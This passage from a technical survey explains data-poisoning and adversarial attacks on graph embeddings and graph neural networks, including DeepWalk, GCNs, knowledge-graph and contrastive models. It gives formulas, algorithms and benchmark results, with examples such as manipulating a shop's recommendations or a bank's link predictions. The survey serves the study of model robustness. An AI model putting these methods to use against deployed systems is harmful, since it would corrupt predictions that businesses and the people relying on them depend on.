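This is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong one, so a negative margin means a misclassification. The attack makes the flips that produce the lowest margins, averaged over ten classifiers. Unlike the general attack, this one needs class labels. It also keeps the classifiers fixed, although the victim will train a new one on the poisoned vectors. Accounting for that retraining would add a third level of optimisation, which Bojchevski and Günnemann left for future work.

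They tried the attack on every paper in Cora-ML, with a budget of three more flips than the target's degree. On average, it caused 77.89% of the targets to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Papers with few links were easier targets. For papers with many links, none of the simple rules succeeded, but the eigenvalue attack often did.

Since every paper served as a target, these rates presumably include some papers that DeepWalk would have misclassified anyway, so the 44-point gap between the two attacks is a more reliable measure of their effect than either rate alone. The budget is also one flip larger than Nettack's, which was already generous. Bojchevski and Günnemann write that their budget ensures that degrees don't change noticeably, but it would let an attacker more than double any target's degree.

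### Attacking chosen links

For link prediction, the attacker has a set of target pairs and wants the real links among them to look unlikely and the missing ones to look likely, without adding or removing a link between any target pair. For instance, a seller who wants a shop's system to recommend his product to certain customers could create links between other customers and other products.

The score for a link between two nodes is the dot product of their vectors. The attacker tries to lower the average precision, which is high when the real links rank above the missing ones. If the two real links among four pairs rank first and third, the average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. If the attack pushes them to third and fourth, it falls to the mean of 1/3 and 2/4, or 0.42. For each candidate flip, the attack estimates the new vectors and computes the average precision over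 the target pairs. It then makes the flips that give the lowest values.

The experiment targeted 10% of the links and three times as many pairs of nodes without a link, or about 800 links and 2,400 unlinked pairs on Cora-ML. The embedding was trained without those 800 links. Flipping roughly 1,000 links, equal to about 12.5% of the network's total, lowered the average precision by almost 10%. The simple rules did clearly less damage.

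Removing links hurt link prediction more than adding them did, the reverse of the result for classification on PolBlogs. Mara and colleagues found a similar but slight difference when they used embeddings to reconstruct a network's original links. Most methods they tested could still recover nearly all the links of a Facebook network after large random changes, so reconstruction seems less fragile than classification.

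The 1,000 flips caused a drop of only 10%, but the attack had to lower the ranking of some 3,200 pairs at once. The seller in the example cares about only a few pairs, and Bojchevski and Günnemann did not measure how many flips it would take to lower the ranking of so few.

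## Other ways to poison an embedding, 2018 onwards

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepWalk and LINE in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, a month after Bojchevski and Günnemann posted their attack. LINE is a related method whose second-order version is equivalent to DeepWalk with a window of one step. Like Bojchevski and Günnemann, they started from the result that DeepWalk factorises a matrix computed from the links, but they used it to get a gradient, which random walks alone don't provide.

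### A gradient through the factorisation

Let $Q = \log M$ be the logarithm of the matrix that DeepWalk factorises. DeepWalk learns two vectors for each node, a vector $x_i$ that the user keeps and a context vector $y_j$ that serves only during training. Training chooses them to minimise the sum of $(Q_{ij} - x_i^\top y_j)^2$. A link therefore affects the attacker's loss $L$ in three stages, because it changes $Q$, which changes the vectors, which change the loss:

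$$\nabla_A L = \nabla_X L\cdot\nabla_Q X\cdot\nabla_A Q$$

The middle factor describes how training responds. At the optimum, the derivative of the training loss with respect to $x_i$ is zero:

$$\sum_j (Q_{ij}-x_i^\top y_j)\,y_j = 0$$

Sun and colleagues hold the context vectors fixed and differentiate this condition, which gives

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial Q_{ij}} = \Big(\sum_{j'} y_{j'}y_{j'}^\top\Big)^{-1} y_j$$

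Mei and Zhu's formula for poisoned training points has the same form, with the matrix in brackets in place of $H$. Because the context vectors stay fixed, each node has its own small matrix. With 128 numbers per vector, this matrix has 16,384 entries, so it is easy to invert.

For the last factor, Sun and colleagues treat the degrees and their total as constants, although every flip changes them. In the five-node graph with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the entry of $Q$ for nodes 4 and 5 is log 5 = 1.61 when the window is one step and there is one negative sample. Adding the link 2–4 raises node 4's degree from 2 to 3 and the sum of degrees from 10 to 12. This lowers the entry to log 4 = 1.39, whereas the gradient predicts no change.

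Missing links cause another difficulty. With a one-step window, the derivative of an entry of $Q$ with respect to its own link is $1/A_{ij}$, which is infinite when the link is missing. The attack therefore gives every missing link a starting weight of 0.001. The derivative is then 1,000 for a missing link and 1 for an existing one, but Sun and colleagues never have to compare the two, because they run additions and deletions as separate attacks.

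The attack then follows the gradient in repeated steps and clips every weight to the range from 0 to 1, as PGD does with pixels. It rounds the resulting weighted graph to whole links only once, at the end. An attacker who can add $f$ links picks the missing links whose weights ended closest to 1, while one who can delete links picks the existing links whose weights ended closest to 0. The budget applies only at this point, so the gradient steps may spread the change over many more links than the attacker can use. Sun and colleagues noted that rounding every few steps would lose less, but they chose the simpler version.

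### Integrity and availability

An integrity attack changes the predicted score of a chosen pair of nodes. Its loss is the similarity of the nodes' vectors, with a plus sign to lower the similarity or a minus sign to raise it. An availability attack makes link prediction worse overall by lowering the scores of real links in a test set and raising those of missing links.

For integrity attacks, Sun and colleagues chose 32 target pairs for each scenario, on Cora, Citeseer and a Facebook network of 4,039 people. To raise a pair's score, the attack usually linked each node to the other's neighbours. A simple rule, linking the target pair to the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank, did about as well. Personalised PageRank measures how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target reaches each node. A seller who wants a shop to recommend his product may therefore not need a gradient.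 The attack also worked when it could not change any of the target pair's links, in which case it tended to connect one node's neighbours with the other's.

The gap between the gradient and simple rules was much larger for availability attacks. The table gives the average precision of link prediction after 300 changes, equal to roughly 5.5% of Cora's links and 8% of Citeseer's.

| Change | DeepWalk, Cora | LINE, Cora | DeepWalk, Citeseer | LINE, Citeseer |
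|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| add at random | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| add by highest degree | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.828 | 0.924 |
| add by gradient | 0.503 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
| delete by gradient | 0.835 | 0.861 | 0.832 | 0.880 |

The test sets contain equal numbers of real and missing links, so guessing would score about 0.5. Adding 300 false links made DeepWalk useless for these pairs on Cora, and even 25 lowered its score to 0.832. But the attack computed its gradient from the test pairs, so the attacker has to know which links the experimenters hid. A real attacker would rarely know in such detail which predictions the victim cares about.

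In a case study, Sun and colleagues built a network of 1,000 authors, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security, in which only 3.6% of the links join the two fields. Of the first 40 links that the availability attack added, 39 joined the two fields. An integrity attack that could only delete links lowered the similarity between two authors, one from each field, from 0.67 to 0.37, and the first two links it deleted lay on the shortest path between them. Bojchevski and Günnemann had looked only at degree and centrality for a pattern in the links an attack changes. In Sun and colleagues' network, checking whether a link joined the two communities would have flagged nearly all the false links.

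### The two routes compared

The eigenvalue method scores each flip as a whole change and accounts for the new degrees, but it leaves out the logarithm in $Q$ and scores only a sample of 20,000 possible additions. The gradient method keeps the logarithm and covers every pair of nodes, but it extrapolates from tiny changes in weight and does not account for the new degrees. The general eigenvalue attack needs one decomposition of the clean graph and then a few multiplications per flip, while the gradient method has to compute derivatives for a full matrix of node pairs at every step. The gradient formula also assumes that the vectors are optimal for the current weights.

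Sun and colleagues' gradient method reduced link prediction accuracy far more than the eigenvalue method did, but the results are not directly comparable because the two groups used different versions of the network and different mixtures of test pairs. The gradient method lowered average precision on Cora by 45% with 300 additions, while the eigenvalue method lowered it on Cora-ML by almost 10% with about 1,000 flips. Bojchevski and Günnemann also found deletions more harmful to link prediction, whereas Sun and colleagues found additions more harmful. The eigenvalue method's sampling may partly explain both differences, because it leaves out nearly all possible additions but no deletions.

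The success of Sun and colleagues' gradient attack is still surprising, because Bojchevski and Günnemann's gradient method had ranked single flips poorly. Sun and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each small step and targeted the scores of particular pairs, whereas the earlier method estimated the total loss from the clean graph alone. Either difference could explain the better result.

### Embedding models as filters

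Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, looked for a single attack that would work on both GCNs and DeepWalk. Their attacker sees the graph and the node features but not the labels, predictions or trained weights, and cannot query the model.

Their method, GF-Attack, treats an embedding model as a graph filter. A filter multiplies the features by a polynomial in a matrix of the graph, which mixes each node's features with those of nodes a few steps away. With $N = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, the filter of a two-layer GCN without its nonlinearity is $(N+I)^2$. For DeepWalk the filter is the average of the walk matrices $P, P^2, \dots, P^K$, and the identity matrix replaces the features. The attack tries to increase the part of the filtered features that a low-rank approximation would lose. It maximises an upper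 bound on that part:

$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lambda_i'^{\,2}\;\cdot\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\|u_i^\top X\|_2^2$$

Here $\lambda_i'$ are the filter's eigenvalues after the flip, from largest to smallest, and $u_i$ are its eigenvectors. GF-Attack predicts the eigenvalues with the same first-order formula as the eigenvalue attack on DeepWalk. The published algorithm updates only the eigenvalues after each candidate flip. With the eigenvectors fixed, the second sum is almost the same for every flip, so the features barely affect which flip the attack chooses.

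Chang and colleagues sum over the 128 smallest eigenvalues. For a GCN, these correspond to the patterns the filter suppresses most. An eigenvalue of −0.9 in $N$ contributes $(1-0.9)^4 = 0.0001$ to the sum, and a flip that raises it to −0.8 multiplies that contribution by 16. The formula alone doesn't explain why amplifying such patterns should cause misclassifications, so the case for the method depends on experimental results.

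In those tests the attacker could flip one link at each target node. On Cora, GF-Attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for RL-S2V and 1.9 for a random flip. Against DeepWalk, Chang and colleagues compared it with Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on single nodes, which, unlike GF-Attack, needs labels. GF-Attack lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on Cora, 12.5 on Citeseer and 7.4 on Pubmed, and the older attack lowered it by 6.3, 12.6 and 3.1. So knowing the labels gave no consistent advantage when the attacker could flip only one link. GF-Attack was also faster, taking 13 seconds per target on Citeseer, compared with 147 for the older attack.

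Not all of these results are from poisoning. Chang and colleagues assume that the model keeps the weights it learned on the clean graph, which makes their attack on GCNs an evasion attack. DeepWalk has no such weights, so their DeepWalk figures presumably come from vectors recomputed on the altered graph.

### Poisoning facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist). Knowledge-graph embeddings give a vector to each entity and each relation, and a scoring function rates how plausible a triple is. In TransE, one of the simplest, the relation works as a step from subject to object, and the score is

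$$f(s,r,o) = -\|e_s+e_r-e_o\|$$

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, pointed out that the attacks on DeepWalk need a model that reduces to matrix factorisation, and many of these models don't. Their attack adds or deletes facts to make one chosen fact look implausible, and it needs only the scoring function and its derivative. It first finds the shift $\epsilon^*$ of an entity's vector that lowers the target's score fastest. Then it looks for facts that hold the entity in place. The value of deleting a fact about the entity $s$ is

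$$f(e_s,e_r,e_o)-\lambda f(e_s+\epsilon^*,e_r,e_o)$$

In an invented example with one-number vectors and $\lambda = 1$, the subject is at 0 and the attacker wants to move it to 0.5. A fact with $e_r=0.3$ and $e_o=0.3$ fits perfectly now, with a score of 0, but would score −0.5 after the move, so deleting it is worth 0.5. A fact with $e_r=0.3$ and $e_o=0.8$ scores −0.5 now and would score 0 after the move, so deleting it is worth −0.5 and the attacker does not delete it. For additions the signs are reversed, so the attacker adds facts that would fit the shifted vector.

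Zhang and colleagues retrained three models after attacking 100 target facts in each of two collections. On WN18, which describes relations between English words, deleting one fact per target cut the share of targets for which TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten from 70% to 26%, while a random deletion left it at 71%. Adding six facts per target lowered it only to 53%. On FB15K, a collection of general facts, four deletions per target lowered it from 49% to 37%. Indirect attacks, which change only facts about neighbouring entities, had much less effect. Five such deletions per target on WN18 left the share at 68%.

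Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to WN18 having fewer facts per entity. WN18 also contains inverse relations, so the same information may appear in both directions, and in some cases the single deletion may have removed the inverse of the target fact. Their scoring rule can also be used to explain predictions, according to *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025). The facts whose removal would do the most harm are also the ones a prediction depends on.

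Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, lowered a target fact's rank by raising the score of a false one. Suppose a bank's system correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with a known criminal. The attacker chooses a decoy, such as "Karl is affiliated with Bob", but can't add it directly, so he adds "Bob is affiliated with Karl". The model DistMult scores a triple by multiplying its three vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, so swapping subject and object doesn't change the score. Training on the reversed fact therefore raises both scores equally.

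With one decoy for each end of the target fact, this attack lowered DistMult's mean reciprocal rank from 0.90 to 0.57 on WN18RR, a version of WN18 without the inverse relations. This measure is 1 when the correct entity always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. The 2019 method of Zhang and colleagues, restricted to additions, lowered DistMult's score to 0.82. Both attacks lowered TransE's score from 0.36 to 0.24.

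One of their variants, which supported each decoy with a chain of two facts, backfired. Against TransE on WN18RR, it raised the target's mean reciprocal rank from 0.36 to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it had also raised the decoys, as it was optimised to do.

### Attacking contrastive learning

Newer embedding methods often use contrastive learning. The training procedure makes two altered copies of the graph, for example by dropping random links and hiding some features, and passes both through the same encoder, usually a GCN. Each node $i$ then has two vectors, $a_i$ from the first copy and $b_i$ from the second. The loss is low when these two are similar to each other and different from the vectors of all other nodes:

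$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{s(a_i,b_i)}{s(a_i,b_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[s(a_i,a_j)+s(a_i,b_j)\big]}, \qquad s(a,b)=\exp\Big(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(a,b)}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, made this loss as large as possible. Their attack, CLGA, trains the encoder, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the links of each copy, and adds the two gradients. If a link happens to be missing from only one copy, the loss pulls the copies back together, which produces a large positive gradient in one and a large negative gradient in the other. These gradients are poor measures of the link's importance, and adding them roughly cancels them out. CLGA sums over several random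 pairs of copies, flips the link with the largest gradient in the direction that increases the loss, and trains the encoder again. Changing 10% of the links in Cora therefore takes more than 500 training runs.

The table shows results for GCA, a contrastive method, on Cora. AUC is the probability that a real link scores higher than a missing one. Metattack and DICE both use class labels. Metattack differentiates through the training of a GCN, while DICE removes links within classes and adds links between them.

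| Attack | Accuracy, 1% of links | Accuracy, 5% | Accuracy, 10% | Link prediction AUC, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue attack | 74.9% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 0.910 |
| CLGA | 73.2% | 71.9% | 68.1% | 0.842 |
| DICE | 77.1% | 76.4% | 72.4% | 0.859 |
| Metattack | 75.9% | 69.3% | 61.7% | 0.850 |

CLGA did more damage than the eigenvalue attack, whose effect on GCA did not grow with its budget. The eigenvalue attack was still competitive against DeepWalk, the model it was designed for. With a budget of 10% of the links, it reduced accuracy to 62.8%, compared with 63.8% for CLGA. Metattack was the strongest on classification at 5% and 10%, but at 10% CLGA was slightly stronger on link prediction, where class labels are less useful to an attacker.

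### What to maximise when the task is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know how the victim will use the vectors has to maximise something other than the victim's errors. The eigenvalue attack and CLGA maximise the embedding's training loss, and GF-Attack maximises the part of the filter's output that a low-rank approximation loses. More recent attacks maximise how far the vectors move. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) chooses the flips that cause the largest expected change in the output of a given filter. *Devil's Hand* (2025) attacks systems in which users add noise to their data for privacy before sending it. It attaches a fake node to each target, with features as unlike the target's as possible.

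None of these quantities reliably predicts how badly a later task will go. The distance that vectors move has the most obvious flaw as a measure of a poisoning attack. If retraining applied the same rotation to every vector, they would all move, but their dot products would stay the same and a newly trained classifier would work as well as before.

A higher training loss is better evidence of harm, but it can also mislead. The contrastive loss penalises similarity between any two nodes, including nodes of the same class. If false links made all the papers on one topic look nearly identical, the loss would rise even though the topic would be easier to classify. CLGA did more damage to classification as its budget grew on all three networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, its damage to link prediction on PolBlogs barely changed, with an AUC of 0.858, 0.860 and 0.856 after flipping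 1%, 5% and 10% of the links. Bojchevski and Günnemann's simple deletion rules had shown a similar mismatch in DeepWalk.

Recent tests suggest that knowing the task still matters more than the choice of substitute. *Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations* (2025) compared attacks on six existing contrastive encoders. At the higher of two attack strengths, GF-Attack lowered their classification accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, while Metattack, which uses labels, lowered it by 23 to 34. Part of this gap may arise because GF-Attack was applied to a whole graph, though Chang and colleagues designed it for single targets. But the attacker in Sun and colleagues' 2018 work, which also reported large drops, knew the task too, including the test pairs.

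DeepWalk remains a common test case. *IGA-LWP* (2026) attacks the prediction of link weights, such as how often two people are in contact, and uses the gradient of a model other than DeepWalk to choose its changes to the graph. On every dataset tested, its altered graphs caused larger errors in DeepWalk than graphs altered by the two attacks it was compared with.

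## Making gradients work on edges, 2019 onwards

The attacks of 2018 had exposed two problems with using gradients on graphs. One was that an ordinary gradient treats the model's weights as fixed, whereas a poisoned model trains on the altered graph. In 2019 Zügner and Günnemann addressed this with Metattack, which differentiates through the whole of training. The second problem was that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a link is either present or absent. Other groups worked on this by letting links take fractional values during the search. Researchers later extended these methods to graphs with millions of nodes.

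### Differentiating through training

Metattack is a global poisoning attack. The attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the victim's model. Metattack uses Nettack's linearised GCN as a surrogate, but doesn't keep the weights fixed as Nettack does. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, and calculate how the loss after training depends on it.

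Suppose that training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

Every step uses the graph, so every set of weights after $\theta_0$ depends on $A$. Differentiating both sides gives a recursion for that dependence:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A), \qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{dA}=0$$

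The meta-gradient is the derivative of the attacker's loss at the end of training:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The term $\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}/\partial A$ is the ordinary gradient, which measures how a link affects the predictions of a model with fixed weights. The other term measures how the link affects the weights that training produces.

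A model with a single weight shows how the recursion works. Let the training loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$, where the number $a$ stands in for the graph, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. The derivative $d\theta_t/da$ starts at 0 and becomes 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after one, two and three steps. It approaches the correct value of 1, since the fully trained weight equals $a$. An attacker who stops the calculation early therefore underestimates how strongly the data affect the model.

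Muñoz-González and colleagues had also differentiated through training steps in 2017, with little success against deep networks. Metattack's surrogate is much simpler, with one weight matrix and no hidden nonlinearity.

### A loss without the test labels

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't have their labels. One option is to raise the loss on the training nodes instead, since a model that fails on its own training data will probably fail elsewhere. This proxy is imperfect because an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still make many errors on other nodes.

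Zügner and Günnemann's alternative is self-training. The attacker first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and records its predicted labels $\hat C_U$ for the unlabelled nodes. He then treats those predictions as if they were correct and tries to raise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{self}} = \mathcal L(V_U, \hat C_U)$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes. The predicted labels only measure the damage, and the surrogate still trains on the known labels.

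The attack then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Train the surrogate from new random weights on the current graph, for 100 steps.
2. Compute the meta-gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse its sign for pairs that already have a link, because the only possible change there is a decrease from 1 to 0.
4. Flip the pair with the highest resulting score, leaving out flips that isolate a node or noticeably change the degree distribution.

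If $g_{uv}$ is the meta-gradient for nodes $u$ and $v$, the score is $g_{uv}(1-2A_{uv})$. An existing link with a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.3, and a missing link with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.2, so the attack removes the existing link. Changing 5% of Cora-ML's links takes 399 flips and therefore 399 training runs.

Metattack corrects for the effect of training but not for the size of an edge flip, because it still chooses flips using a derivative, which is only reliable for small changes. It recomputes the gradient after each flip, which at least keeps the errors of many flips from building up unnoticed.

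### Cheaper versions

The exact meta-gradient needs memory for one value per pair of nodes and for the weights at every training step. Zügner and Günnemann tested two shortcuts. The first-order approximation sets $d\theta_T/dA$ to zero, which leaves the ordinary gradient of a trained model. The other shortcut adds up the ordinary gradients from all the training steps:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\tilde\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{self}}(\tilde\theta_t, A)\Big]$$

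The tilde means that the calculation treats each set of weights as a constant. The sum needs no second derivatives and no record of past weights. It favours flips that would have raised the loss on average across training over flips that matter only at the end.

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph with 5% of its links changed. DICE, the random attack based on class labels, uses the true labels of all the nodes.

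| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| first-order approximation | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| summed gradients, $\lambda=1$ | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| summed gradients, $\lambda=0.5$ | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| meta-gradient, training loss | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| meta-gradient, predicted labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| meta-gradient, true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

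The first-order attack was weaker than DICE on all three networks. Including the effect of training made the attack much stronger. With predicted labels, the error rate was nearly three times that under the first-order attack on PolBlogs and about 40% higher on Cora-ML. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a logistic regression that used only the papers' words and not their citations.

Having the true labels didn't always help the attacker. On Cora-ML, the attack did less damage with them than with predicted labels. Choosing one flip at a time is probably too rough a method for a better objective to reliably produce a better result. Shortening the unrolled training from 100 steps to ten raised the error rate on Cora-ML to 29.7%, but lowered it to 29.9% on Citeseer and 17.4% on PolBlogs.

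Metattack's effect depends heavily on its budget. With 1% of the links changed, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML was 17.0%, which is hardly distinguishable from the clean rate. With 10% changed, it was 34.5%. The attacker also needs to see much of the network. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes and had a budget of 10%, the error rate was 21.2% on Cora-ML and 28.7% on Citeseer, where the clean rate was 28.5%.

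### Bad weights or bad links

A poisoned GCN can fail because it learned bad weights in training or because it makes its predictions on a graph with false links. Zügner and Günnemann separated these causes on Cora-ML by training one GCN on the clean graph and another on a copy with 25% of the links changed, then swapping their weights. Almost all the damage came from training. With clean weights, a GCN classified 85% of the nodes correctly on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned graph. With weights from the poisoned graph, it classified only 52% correctly on the clean graph.

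Nettack kept the weights fixed and still poisoned its targets successfully because it could make several changes at a single node, enough to outnumber the node's real links. By contrast, a global budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 399 flips for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes get no false link. An attacker therefore gains more by corrupting the weights that all the nodes share.

Metattack chose those flips to disrupt training, so the 83% also does not mean that a GCN with fixed weights is robust. The next group of attacks chose flips against a fixed model and did much more harm to it.

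### Links as probabilities

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) from images. They give every pair of nodes a number $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and define the altered graph as

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1-2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}$$

Setting $s_{ij}=0.3$ gives a missing link a weight of 0.3 and reduces an existing link's weight from 1 to 0.7. The model can process these fractional links, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as on an image. At the end, the attacker treats each $s_{ij}$ as the probability of flipping the pair $(i,j)$.

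Sun and colleagues had also used fractional links against DeepWalk in 2018, but they applied the budget only when they rounded at the end. Xu and colleagues apply it after every step by projecting the numbers onto the set where each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most the budget $\Delta$. The projection of a vector $a$ has a simple form:

$$\Pi(a) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(a - \mu)$$

Clipping replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. If the clipped entries sum to no more than the budget $\Delta$, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the amount to subtract from every entry before clipping so that the clipped entries sum to exactly $\Delta$.

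Suppose a gradient step produces the values (1.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1) for four possible flips and the budget is one. Clipping alone gives a sum of 2.2, which exceeds the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.45$ from each value first gives (0.75, 0.25, −0.05, −0.35), and clipping turns this into (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which sums to 1. Bisection finds $\mu$ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For example, the sum is 1.1 at $\mu=0.4$ and 0.9 at $\mu=0.5$, so the right value lies between them.

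The projection subtracts the same amount from each flip's entry in the vector. An entry stays above zero only if its gradient raises it faster than this subtraction lowers it, and most entries become zero.

To obtain a real graph, Xu and colleagues draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most damaging set within the budget. In the example, a draw contains only the first flip with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 and only the second with probability 0.06. It contains both with probability 0.19, and the attacker then discards it because it exceeds the budget.

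Even with fractional links, a small change can have the opposite effect of a whole one. In the one-layer example from the 2018 attacks, the score of the correct class fell from 0.55 to 0.547 when a new link had a weight of 0.13, then rose to 0.59 at full weight. Gradient steps would settle near 0.13 and give that link a 13% chance of being added, although adding it would help the victim. The attacker partly guards against this by comparing the actual losses of 20 complete graphs before choosing one.

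### Attacking a fixed model and a retrained one

Xu and colleagues tested PGD on a fixed GCN with 5% of the links changed. They used two losses, cross-entropy and a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss. The greedy attack in the table flips one link at a time, using a gradient that doesn't account for retraining. The figures are error rates in percent on 1,000 test nodes.

| Attack on a fixed GCN | Cora | Citeseer |
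|---|---|---|
| none | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| greedy gradient | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

The greedy attack did more damage here than Metattack, so the ordinary gradient is a useful guide when the weights are fixed. PGD did even more, which suggests that choosing all the link changes together helps. The damage grew more slowly than the budget. On Cora, PGD raised the error rate to about 28% by changing 5% of the links, 33% with 10% and 40% with 20%.

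For a model that retrains, Xu and colleagues wrote the attack as a min–max problem:

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{W}\; \sum_i f_i(s, W)$$

The attack loss $f_i$ is low when the model misclassifies node $i$. The attacker changes the flips $s$ to lower the total loss, while retraining changes the weights $W$ to raise it. The algorithm alternates between 20 training steps on the current fractional graph and one PGD step on the flips. It never differentiates through training, so each PGD step uses the current weights and doesn't account for how retraining will change them.

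After the model was retrained this way, its error rates were 30.8% on Cora and 37.5% on Citeseer under min–max with cross-entropy, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% under Metattack, so neither attack was clearly better. Xu and colleagues caution that the retrained weights may be worse than those from ordinary training, which would raise the error rates even without an attack.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

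Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, kept the flips whole and replaced the gradient with an average. Their simplest illustration is the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, yet its gradient at $x=0$ is conventionally zero. Integrated gradients, a method that researchers had developed to explain predictions on images, average the gradient over the whole path instead. For a missing link, the average over $m$ points is

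$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ij}}\bigg|_{A_{ij}=k/m}$$

where $F$ is the model's output or its loss. If only this link changes, the average approaches the exact difference between having the link and not having it. In the one-layer example, the gradient at zero was −0.05, although the full link raises the score by 0.041. An average over four points gives 0.054 and one over 20 points gives 0.044, so even a few points are enough to correct the sign.

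But following a separate path for every pair of nodes would take too long on a large graph, so Wu and colleagues describe paths that change the whole matrix at once. The paths start from a graph with no links to score removals, and from one with every possible link to score additions. Each value measures a link's share of a joint change, which may differ from the effect of flipping that link alone. On the neighbourhood of one node, they compared the values from 20 points with the effect of deleting each link in turn and found them consistent.

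IG-JSMA adapts the saliency-map attack on images to graphs. It uses integrated gradients to find the links and features that most affect the score of the predicted class, then flips the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the allowed number of changes. Unlike Metattack and Nettack, the published algorithm computes its importance scores only once.

Of 100 random targets per network, 4% on Cora, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on PolBlogs were still classified correctly after attacks using ordinary gradients. With integrated gradients, the shares were 0%, 1% and 1%. Ordinary gradients had left little room for improvement. In Nettack's results on citation networks, exact scores had also brought only a small gain over gradients.

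### Losses that waste the budget

An attacker with an accurate gradient can still choose poor edge flips by maximising the wrong loss. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) noticed that cross-entropy sometimes rose steadily during a global attack while the model's accuracy returned almost to its clean level. The loss rose because the attack was making the model more confident in its wrong predictions on nodes it already misclassified.

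Perturbing an example that the model already misclassifies hardly matters on images, but in a global attack on a graph all the nodes share one budget, so every edge flip used on such a node is wasted. An attacker who wants the most errors should also prefer nodes near the decision boundary, which probably need fewer flips.

The difference between the losses is clearest with two classes. Let $d$ be the logit of a node's correct class minus that of the wrong one, so the model classifies the node correctly when $d$ is positive. The table shows how fast each loss rises as $d$ falls, which determines how much the attack focuses on that node.

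| Node | $d$ | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidently wrong | −3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| narrowly wrong | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| narrowly right | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| confidently right | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy puts the most weight on the node the model gets most wrong. The Carlini–Wagner loss ignores wrong predictions but treats all correct ones alike, so an attacker may use the whole budget on nodes the model classifies confidently without changing any prediction. This loss had worked very well in attacks on images, where the attacker doesn't have to choose between images.

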